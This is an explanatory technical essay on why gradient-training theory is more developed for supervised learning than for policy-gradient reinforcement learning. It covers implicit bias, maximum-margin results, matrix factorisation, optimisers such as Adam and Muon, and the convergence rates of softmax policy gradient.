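# Why Gradient Training Is Better Understood for Supervised Learning than for Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning

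## The two training objectives and the two questions theory asks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The usual way to set them is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how a measure of performance changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the measure. In supervised learning, the measure comes from examples with correct answers attached. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output and receives a number, the reward, instead of a correct answer, and training aims to raise the average reward. Policy-gradient methods also use gradient steps to do this.

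Developers of language models use both kinds of training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. This is supervised in form because the text contains the right answer. Many developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given good responses. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. It starts from a model called the base model and uses rewards from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks answers. Theorists can explain a good deal about how supervised training behaves but much less about policy-gradient training, even when the network is the same.

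### One model, two objectives

A policy is a model that assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ given an input $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. (In problems with several steps, people speak of actions and states instead of outputs and inputs.) In a softmax policy, the network computes a score $z_y$ for each output, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by

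$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z_{y'})}.$$

Logits can be any real numbers. Only the differences between them affect the output probabilities, since adding the same constant to all of them cancels out. No finite difference gives any output a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct answer is C, so the policy puts most of its probability on a wrong answer.

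Supervised training would attach the label C to the question and minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the log-probability of the correct output $y^*$ over a labelled dataset $D$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*) \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big].$$

Here the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, and it falls towards zero as the probability of C approaches one. For a softmax policy, a gradient step raises the correct output's logit in proportion to one minus that output's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its output's probability. In the example, the direction of the step is $(-0.7, -0.2, +0.9)$.

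Reinforcement learning would replace the label with a reward function $r(x,y)$, say 1 for C and 0 otherwise, and maximise expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

For the three-answer question, $J$ is 0.1, the probability of producing C. In $L$, the data are fixed and $\theta$ appears only inside the logarithm, whereas in $J$, $\theta$ determines the distribution from which the outputs are sampled.

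A language model applies the softmax to one token at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) treats the finished response as a single action. That makes the problem a bandit, where one decision is followed by one reward and there are no later states.

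### From expected reward to an update

For a single input, expected reward is the sum $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. The reward of a given output does not depend on the parameters, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y).$$

This is correct but useless for a language model, which has far more possible responses than anyone could list. The way out is the log-derivative identity. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla \pi_\theta(y) / \pi_\theta(y)$, and therefore $\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$. Substituting gives

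$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The sum is now an average over the policy's own outputs, so a handful of samples can estimate it. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, carries out the same derivation for a sequence of decisions. There the probability of a whole episode also includes terms for the environment's response to each action, but those terms do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. A policy-gradient method therefore needs no model of the environment.

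The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Sample an output from the policy, look up its reward, and update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. Training on outputs sampled from the current policy is called on-policy. Theorists often study the exact gradient instead, meaning the average over all possible outputs, with no sampling noise at all.

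Practitioners rarely use the raw reward. They subtract a baseline $b$, a number that may depend on the input but not on the sampled output. This leaves the average gradient alone because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A baseline does change individual updates, sometimes a lot. Without one, nine in ten samples on the three-answer question receive zero reward on average and leave the logits unchanged, while the tenth, a C, moves them by $(-0.7, -0.2, +0.9)$ times the learning rate. With a baseline of 0.1, the expected reward, a sampled C moves the logits by $(-0.63, -0.18, +0.81)$, and a sampled A moves them by $(-0.03, +0.02, +0.01)$. The policy therefore learns from a wrong answer, although it partly learns to prefer B, which is also wrong. The average update is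 $(-0.07, -0.02, +0.09)$ with or without the baseline. With this baseline, the gradient is multiplied by the advantage, which is the reward of an output minus the policy's expected reward.

Reinforcement learning for language models now mostly uses descendants of REINFORCE. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) reuses each batch, commonly for one to four gradient steps according to Lambert. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and PPO corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that a sample stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. PPO takes its baseline from a second network that predicts future reward. Group Relative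 Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that network and instead samples several responses to the same prompt, scoring each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Either method can include a penalty on how far the policy's probability distribution is from a reference model's, measured by KL divergence. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that many recent projects on reasoning switch the penalty off.

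### How alike the two updates are

Put side by side, the two kinds of training look almost the same. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, write them in one notation for a simplified language model whose prompts each have a single correct response:

$$\text{supervised:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \nabla \log p_w(y^* \mid x)$$

$$\text{REINFORCE:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \eta\, r\, \nabla \log p_w(y \mid x), \quad y \text{ sampled}.$$

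$w$ is the parameter vector, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_w$ is the policy. The reward $r$ is 1 if the sample equals $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The REINFORCE update is therefore identical to the supervised update when the sample is correct, and zero when it is wrong.

Other papers take the similarity further. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a special case of policy gradient in which the samples come from a fixed dataset and every advantage equals 1. *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning* (Benhamou, 2019) does the reverse, rewriting policy gradient as cross-entropy minimisation with returns in place of labels. If these similarities were all that mattered, theorems about supervised learning should carry over to policy gradient with little work.

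Benhamou notes that the analogy between policy-gradient and supervised training holds only as long as actions have little or no influence on the environment. The analogy is limited even in a bandit, where there is no environment to influence. When the policy-gradient objective is rewritten as a supervised-style loss, that loss has the right gradient only at the current parameters and for the current batch of samples. After one step, the policy produces different outputs, so the next step descends a different loss. A supervised learner descends the same function throughout training, and most of what theorists have proved about supervised training relies on that.

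### Two questions about training

One question concerns optimisation dynamics, meaning the path and speed of the parameters during training. Theorists ask whether the method reaches the best achievable value, how many steps it needs, and where it stalls. To make these questions easier to analyse, they often let the step size shrink to zero. The parameters then move smoothly according to a differential equation called gradient flow, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$ for a loss or $d\theta/dt = \nabla J(\theta)$ for a reward.

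The other question comes up only when training can succeed in more than one way. Suppose someone new to a town sees buses leave at 8:00, 8:20 and 8:40. Those times fit both "every twenty minutes" and "every twenty minutes until nine, then once an hour", but only the first rule predicts a bus at 9:20. The observations don't settle which rule is right, so a newcomer who picks the simpler one is relying on their own preference for simplicity.

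Training methods tend to reach particular solutions among many that fit equally well, without an explicit term that favors them. Theorists call this tendency implicit bias. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and has a single training example with input $(1,1)$ and target 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, including $(2,0)$ and $(100,-98)$. The gradient of the squared error lies along the direction $(1,1)$, so gradient descent changes both weights equally. If it starts from $(0,0)$, it ends at $(1,1)$, the shortest weight vector that fits. If it starts from $(2,-1)$, it ends at $(2.5,-0.5)$, so the solution depends on the starting point as well as the method. In linear regression generally, when many weight vectors fit equally well, gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest one. In logistic regression on separable data, it converges toward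 the boundary with the widest margin.

Different policies can also earn the same reward. When only the final answer is rewarded, a model that reasons directly to it can score the same as one that writes pages of digressions first. The question of implicit bias is which of these models policy gradient produces.

### The gap as of 2024, and since

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) notes that implicit bias had been studied extensively in supervised learning but was "far less understood in optimal control (reinforcement learning)". Optimal control is the problem of steering a system at the lowest cost, and in its broadest form it is equivalent to reinforcement learning. The paper studies a classic version with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Researchers had already proved that policy gradient converges in this setting, but typically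 under assumptions that left only one optimal controller, so implicit bias could not affect which one training reached.

*Analyses of Policy Gradient for Language Model Finetuning and Optimal Control* (Razin, 2024), a seminar talk that March, extended the contrast to optimisation dynamics. One slide cites thirteen groups of authors for supervised learning and three for reinforcement learning, but the lists are only examples, so the count is a rough sign of how much research each area had received. The claim is also stronger for implicit bias than for optimisation. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe work from around 2020 onwards that proved policy gradient converges for softmax policies, at first only in the limit of infinitely many steps and later with explicit rates.

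Supervised learning is better understood in the sense that it has more theoretical results, and they more often establish exactly where training ends up. Like the results for policy gradients, they mostly concern simplified models, and no one has a full theory of how large networks learn from labels.

Theory has advanced since 2024, though theorists still describe a gap. In January 2026, *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari) called the study of how updates on one example affect predictions on others "underexplored in RL". That same month, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues) proved which of several equally rewarded solutions policy gradient selects in a one-layer model. By November, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) had proved convergence guarantees for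 simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, but it still said that principled guidance for methodology "remains limited".

Why should two such similar updates be so unequal in theory? There are four candidate causes, and the evidence for each comes later.

- **The shape of the objective.** Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, whereas expected reward is not concave in them, even with a handful of outputs and exact gradients.
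- **Sampling.** A real policy-gradient step sees a few outputs, and if the good ones are rare it may see none of them.
- **Data that change with the policy.** Each update alters which outputs, and in longer tasks which situations, the policy trains on next. An early mistake can therefore shape the later data.
- **Credit assignment.** A language model may make thousands of token choices before one number arrives. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard approach attributes that same final reward to every decision. Such a reward, given once for the finished response, is an outcome reward. A process reward scores each step, which eases the problem for anyone who can obtain one.

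All four are present at once in a language model, so when a training run goes badly, researchers can rarely tell which of them caused it. Simplified problems can separate them. Using an exact gradient removes the sampling noise, using a bandit removes the later states, and training on labelled data removes all four.

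## Logistic regression on separable data: a supervised problem with a full answer

Labelled data removes those four difficulties, but it leaves open which of many good solutions training reaches. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues drew attention to that question in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images but scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels also fitted the training set perfectly, but it scored 85.75% on new images.

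A network that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels could also fit the true training labels, with a training loss just as close to zero, and still be wrong about most other images. Regularisation, meaning extra terms or tricks that keep a model simple, was the usual explanation for why this doesn't happen. But Zhang and colleagues had switched all of it off in the 85.75% run, and adding two common kinds raised the score only to 89.05%. Something besides the loss must explain why training found a good solution. The experiment doesn't identify what, since the architecture and the data matter too, but the training method was an obvious candidate. Theorists began studying it in models simple enough to solve by hand.

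### Least squares from a zero start

The earlier example, in which two weights had to add up to 2, is a special case of a general result with a short proof. Suppose a linear model has more weights than training examples. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let $y$ be the vector of targets. If the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors $w$ satisfy $Xw = y$ exactly.

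A stochastic gradient step on the squared error of example $i$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, e_i\, x_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the prediction error. Each step adds a multiple of one input. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs forever, and only one such sum fits all the targets. Any other solution differs from it by a vector $v$ with $Xv = 0$. That $v$ is perpendicular to every input, so by Pythagoras the other solution is longer. If gradient descent fits the data, it therefore ends at the shortest solution, whichever examples it samples and in whatever order.

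This tells us where training ends, and it is tempting to conclude that short solutions generalise well. Zhang and colleagues found a reason for caution. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first processed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved to 0.6%. (The minimum-norm result doesn't carry over to policy gradient in linear control either.)

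### The maximum-margin theorem

Classification looks harder, because no finite weights minimise the loss. Suppose each label is $+1$ or $-1$, and flip the sign of every input with a negative label, so that a correct classifier gives every example a positive score $w \cdot x_n$. The data are linearly separable if some $w$ manages this. The logistic loss is

$$L(w) = \sum_n \log\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot x_n}\big),$$

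which is the cross-entropy of a softmax policy with two outputs whose logits differ by the score. Doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers this loss, so the weights keep growing. Their direction, though, is all that determines the predicted classes.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the direction. After $t$ steps of gradient descent,

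$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n.$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than $\log \log t$. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. The theorem holds for any starting point and any fixed step size below a threshold set by the data and the curvature of the loss.

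The proof first shows that the weights diverge. Let $w_*$ be any vector that separates the data. Moving the weights along $w_*$ raises every score, which lowers every term of the loss, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero, so the weights and every score must go to infinity.

In the tail of the logistic loss, where the score $s$ is large, the slope is close to $-e^{-s}$, so each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. The examples nearest the boundary have the lowest scores and soon supply nearly all of the gradient. In the limit, the weight vector is a sum of these nearest examples, called support vectors, with non-negative coefficients. These are exactly the optimality conditions for the maximum-margin problem.

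Two examples are enough to see it happen. Put them at $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with positive labels, and replace the logistic loss with $e^{-s}$, which has the same tail and gives a formula. Under gradient flow from zero,

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2e^{-2w_1}, \quad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = e^{-w_2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1 = \tfrac12 \ln(1+4t), \quad w_2 = \ln(1+t).$$

| Time $t$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss | $w_1/w_2$ | Margin |
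|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.40 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 4.15 | 6.91 | 0.00125 | 0.60 | 0.857 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.60 | 13.82 | 0.00000125 | 0.55 | 0.876 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.894 |

At the start, the example at $(2,0)$ contributes twice as much to the gradient because its input is twice as long, so the weights move in the direction $(2,1)$. By time 10 that example has a score of 3.7 and the other only 2.4. The factors $e^{-s}$ are now 0.024 and 0.091, so the example at $(0,1)$ dominates the gradient and the direction of the weights turns towards it. The direction converges to $(1,2)$, where both examples are equally far from the boundary. A third example at $(3,3)$ would have almost no effect by time 10, because at the weights reached by then its score would be 12.8 and its factor about three millionths.

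The table also shows how slowly the margin grows. Between time 1,000 and time 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the margin rises only from 0.857 to 0.876. In general, the loss falls like $1/t$, while the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ for almost every dataset. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson et al., 2019) shows that enlarging the steps as the gradient vanishes gives a much faster rate, $\log(t)/\sqrt{t}$, for the exponential loss.

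This slowness helps explain a result that looks like overfitting. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Both changes are expected in the linear theory. The margin is still improving, which can correct some mistakes, but the weights are also growing, which makes the model more confident about the mistakes that remain. Because the network isn't linear, the run illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it.

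The theorem extends to more than two classes. With a softmax over linear logits and the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent approaches the multi-class maximum-margin solution for almost every separable dataset. If the model has an intercept, treated as a weight on a constant input of 1, gradient descent includes the intercept in the norm it minimises, so the resulting boundary generally differs from that of a standard support vector machine.

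### Deeper networks

Much of this carries over to homogeneous networks, meaning those where multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$ for some fixed order $k$. Networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) have this property if they have no bias terms, with $k$ equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight of such a network with three layers multiplies its output by eight.

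Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume homogeneity, a loss with an exponential tail, some mild regularity, and a moment in training after which the network classifies every training example correctly. From that moment on, they follow the quantity

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log\big(1/L(\theta)\big)}{\|\theta\|^k},$$

written here for the exponential loss. It approximates the margin after correcting for the size of the weights, and the approximation becomes exact as the weights grow. Lyu and Li proved that it never decreases under gradient flow. They also proved that any direction the parameters approach satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for maximising the margin. In logistic regression, those conditions guarantee the best possible margin. In a deep network they don't, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to build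 examples where gradient descent ends with a smaller one. Their result for ordinary gradient descent, with steps of finite size, also requires a smooth network, which leaves out ReLU.

Lyu and Li's theorem left open whether the direction converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out under gradient flow for homogeneous networks made of standard parts such as ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. Their proof also begins late in training, once the loss is low enough that every example is classified correctly. Homogeneity excludes biases and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it), so the theorem doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind language models. Ji and Telgarsky also trained a DenseNet, which has both features,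 and its margins still stabilized. They left explaining this as an open problem.

### Matrix factorisation and the limits of norms

With squared loss, adding even one layer makes the answer much less clear. Suppose we have a few measurements of a large matrix, such as some of its entries, and want to recover the whole matrix. We can write the matrix as $UU^\top$ and run gradient descent on $U$, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues found that this often recovered the right matrix even with far too few measurements to determine it. They conjectured that gradient descent with tiny steps and a start near zero finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. They proved this for the case where the matrices that define the measurements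 commute, meaning they can be multiplied in any order with the same result.

At first the evidence was encouraging. Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved that gradient descent started from small values approximately recovers a low-rank matrix from measurements of it. A matrix's rank is the number of linearly independent rows it has. Their proof assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, a condition called restricted isometry.

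Then Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample to the whole idea of norm minimisation, in a problem with one missing entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the missing entry to 0 minimises both the nuclear norm and the ordinary Euclidean norm. Gradient flow on a factorisation can instead send that entry to infinity, because the flow never changes the sign of the determinant. If the determinant starts positive, the product of the two diagonal entries must stay above the product of the other two, which approaches 1. As the bottom-right entry falls to 0, the missing top-left entry must therefore grow without limit. Razin and Cohen proved that this happens with probability at least one half over the random initialisation, provided that the layers start suitably balanced. Every norm of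 the matrix then grows to infinity while the matrix approaches rank 1.

So perhaps the bias is towards low rank. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) explains how that would happen. Near zero, each component of the matrix grows exponentially, and larger components grow faster. When all entries are observed, a component of size $\mu$ emerges after a time of about $\frac{1}{2\mu}\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting matrix, so a component of size 4 emerges in a quarter of the time taken by one of size 1. In effect, training fits a rank-1 matrix first and adds another rank only if the fit is still imperfect. The paper also refutes the nuclear-norm conjecture with a 4-by-4 problem in which gradient flow converges to a rank-1 solution of nuclear norm 20,002, although a rank-2 solution has norm 400. Its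 explanation assumes a vanishingly small starting matrix, a clear gap between the largest component and the next, and further technical conditions after the first phase.

### What the proofs rely on

The most basic requirement of both arguments is a fixed dataset. In least squares, the training inputs determine in advance which weight vectors gradient descent can reach from zero. In logistic regression, the support vectors belong to a dataset that stays the same throughout training. If the examples changed with the weights, neither argument would work as it stands.

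The convexity of cross-entropy also helps, because it rules out bad local minima when the logits are linear. But Soudry and colleagues prove the maximum-margin theorem without requiring convexity. They use a weaker condition, that the loss decreases smoothly to zero as the score rises and its slope doesn't vanish on badly misclassified examples.

The condition on the slope means that the gradient stays large while the loss is large. If an example has a score of $-7$, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.0009, and the slope of the logistic loss is $-0.999$, close to its maximum size. If we replace the loss with one minus the expected reward, where the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, the new function meets every condition of the theorem except this one. It is smooth, decreases to zero and has the right exponential tail, but at a score of $-7$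 its slope is only about $-0.0009$, and the slope tends to zero as the score gets worse.

Finally, sampling noise fades as the model fits the data. A stochastic step in least squares is proportional to the error on one example, so once all the errors are zero, the step is zero whichever example is sampled. Policy-gradient noise does not necessarily fade this way.

### Large steps and other optimisers

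These theorems leave out much of how developers train large networks, including the step sizes they use. Near a minimum with curvature $a$, a gradient step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta a$. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, that factor is below $-1$, and the parameters swing back and forth across the minimum, farther each time. With a step size of 0.1, for instance, the threshold is 20, and a curvature of 25 gives a factor of $-1.5$. Classical proofs assume a step size small enough to avoid this, as do Soudry and colleagues.

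Real networks don't stay in that safe region. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, during full-batch training, where each step uses the whole dataset. The sharpness typically stayed just above $2/\eta$, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods. According to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), the sharpness first climbs to this threshold, and with cross-entropy it drops again later in training. Gradient flow, the tool behind most of the results above, can't describe the oscillations because it has no step size and therefore no threshold.

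*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) proposed a replacement called the central flow, a smooth path that averages out the oscillations. For gradient descent, it follows gradient flow but never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. The original derivation was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derived the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, under the assumption that the loss forms a sharp valley. Convergence is still very hard to prove for large steps. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) describes such a proof as "currently out of reach" even for a function of two variables whose minima are the points with $xy = 1$.

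Another problem is that developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They usually use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so behaves roughly like a method that uses only each gradient's sign. On the two-example problem above, a sign-based method would raise both weights equally and stay on the direction $(1,1)$, never turning towards $(1,2)$. The direction $(1,1)$ also maximises a margin, but one measured against the largest single weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) instead of the Euclidean length.

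The margin that Adam favours depends on details such as the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that full-batch Adam favours the $\ell_\infty$ margin, but constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin separator. Signum, a simpler method that steps by the sign of an averaged gradient, reaches the $\ell_\infty$ solution at any batch size. Earlier work, reviewed in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), had found a Euclidean bias for Adam in homogeneous networks. The bias also depends heavily on a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than that constant, the rescaling no longer has any effect and Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum.

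Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and makes the singular values of each update equal. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that Muon maximises a margin measured against the largest singular value of the weights. The proof covers linear classification of separable data and assumes that Muon equalises the singular values exactly, but developers run a version that does so only approximately.

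## Choosing among a few outputs with exact reward gradients

Suppose a policy chooses among three outputs, each with its own freely adjustable logit, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Only one of the four candidate causes remains in this setting, the shape of the objective, and it alone can make training hundreds of times slower than training with labels.

### The logit equation

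The logits are now the parameters, so write $\theta_a$ for the logit of output $a$, $\pi_a$ for its probability, $r_a$ for its reward, and $V = \sum_a \pi_a r_a$ for expected reward. In a softmax, raising $\theta_a$ slightly changes the probability of $a$ at the rate $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ and the probability of every other output $b$ at the rate $-\pi_a\pi_b$. The gradient of expected reward is therefore

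$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_a(1-\pi_a)\,r_a - \sum_{b \neq a}\pi_a\pi_b\, r_b = \pi_a\,(r_a - V),$$

and under gradient flow each logit obeys

$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi_a\,(r_a - V).$$

The bracket is the advantage of $a$. Outputs with above-average reward gain and the rest lose, which is what anyone would want. The trouble comes from the factor $\pi_a$, because it makes a rare output learn slowly however good it is. Cross-entropy with the best output $y^*$ as its label has no such factor:

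$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \mathbf{1}[a = y^*] - \pi_a,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = y^*]$ is 1 for the best output and 0 for the others.

Take a policy that nearly always produces a mediocre output:

| Output | Probability | Reward | Logit gradient under reward | Logit gradient under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.00108 | +0.99 |
| Mediocre | 0.98 | 0.9 | +0.00784 | −0.98 |
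| Worst | 0.01 | 0 | −0.00892 | −0.01 |

Expected reward is 0.892, so the best output has an advantage of 0.108 and the mediocre one only 0.008. But the mediocre output is 98 times as likely, so its logit grows seven times as fast. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the best output's probability falls at first even though its logit is rising. It drops to about 0.6% before it recovers, and takes roughly 2,000 units of time to reach one half, compared with about 3 under cross-entropy.

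Training on reward can be slow even without a mediocre output. With one correct output (reward 1) and one wrong output (reward 0), a policy that initially gives the correct output a probability of 0.001 takes about 506 units of time to reach one half when trained on reward, and about 4 when trained with cross-entropy. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 500,000 and 7 units, respectively.

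*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this case neatly. When rewards are 0 or 1, expected reward on a prompt is just the probability $p$ of success, and the log-likelihood of success is $\log p$. Their gradients differ by a factor of $1/p$, because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The log-likelihood also has the expansion

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \cdots,$$

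and if we keep only the first term, we get expected reward minus a constant. Expected reward is thus a first-order approximation to the supervised objective, good when $p$ is near 1 and poor when success is rare. The paper's method adds back more of the missing terms as it draws more samples. On mathematical reasoning, it needed up to 20 times less sampling at test time than GRPO for comparable results.

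### Non-concavity and the rate of convergence

Expected reward is not concave in the logits, even with only two outputs. If their rewards are 1 and 0, expected reward is an S-shaped function of the first output's logit minus the second's. It is almost 0 at a difference of −10 and exactly 0.5 at a difference of 0. If it were concave, it would be at least 0.25 at the midpoint, −5, but it is only 0.007 there. The same flat tail is why the maximum-margin theorem does not cover expected reward.

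Every component of the gradient is tiny whenever the policy is almost certain of one output, good or bad. These flat regions aren't local maxima, because by the logit equation the gradient is zero at finite logits only if all the rewards are equal. A proof of convergence still has to show that training doesn't get stuck in one of them.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, did this with a version of the Łojasiewicz inequality, which says that the gradient can't be small while the objective is still far from its best value. If $a^*$ is the only best output, then

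$$\|\nabla V\| \;\ge\; \pi_{a^*}\,(r_{a^*} - V).$$

For a bandit, the inequality holds because its right-hand side is the gradient's component for $a^*$, and a vector is at least as long as any of its components. The factor $\pi_{a^*}$ makes the inequality weak, but Mei and colleagues showed that no version can omit it. In their example, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best output has a tiny probability $2\epsilon$. Expected reward is then more than half a point below the maximum, while the gradient's length is at most $3\epsilon$.

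The rate follows in a few steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the curvature of expected reward never exceeds 5/2, so a gradient step of size 2/5 raises $V$ by at least a fifth of the squared gradient. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap to the best reward after $t$ steps, and let $c$ be the smallest probability that the best output has at any point in training. Each step then reduces the gap by at least $c^2\delta_t^2/5$, which gives

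$$\delta_t \le \frac{5}{c^2\, t}.$$

The bound is useful only if $c$ is positive. Mei and colleagues proved that it is, using an earlier proof by Agarwal and colleagues that the best output's probability tends to 1. They also proved a lower bound of the same form. For large $t$, the gap is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best outputs.

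So exact policy gradient finds the best output, and its error eventually shrinks like $1/t$. Cross-entropy loss on separable data also falls like $1/t$, so the two kinds of training have the same long-run rate but different constants. If the best output's probability never falls below 0.1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 50,000 steps. If that probability falls to 0.01, the same guarantee takes 5 million steps. The bound is very loose, though. In the example with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, the error reaches 0.05 after about 5,000 steps of size 2/5, whereas the bound guarantees this only after nearly 3 million.

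The constant is hard to predict because it depends on the policy's whole path during training. Mei and colleagues ran exact policy gradient on three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from two similar policies that both gave the worst output a probability of 0.94. When the best output started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal within 100 steps. When they swapped those two probabilities, the policy first concentrated on the second-best output and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

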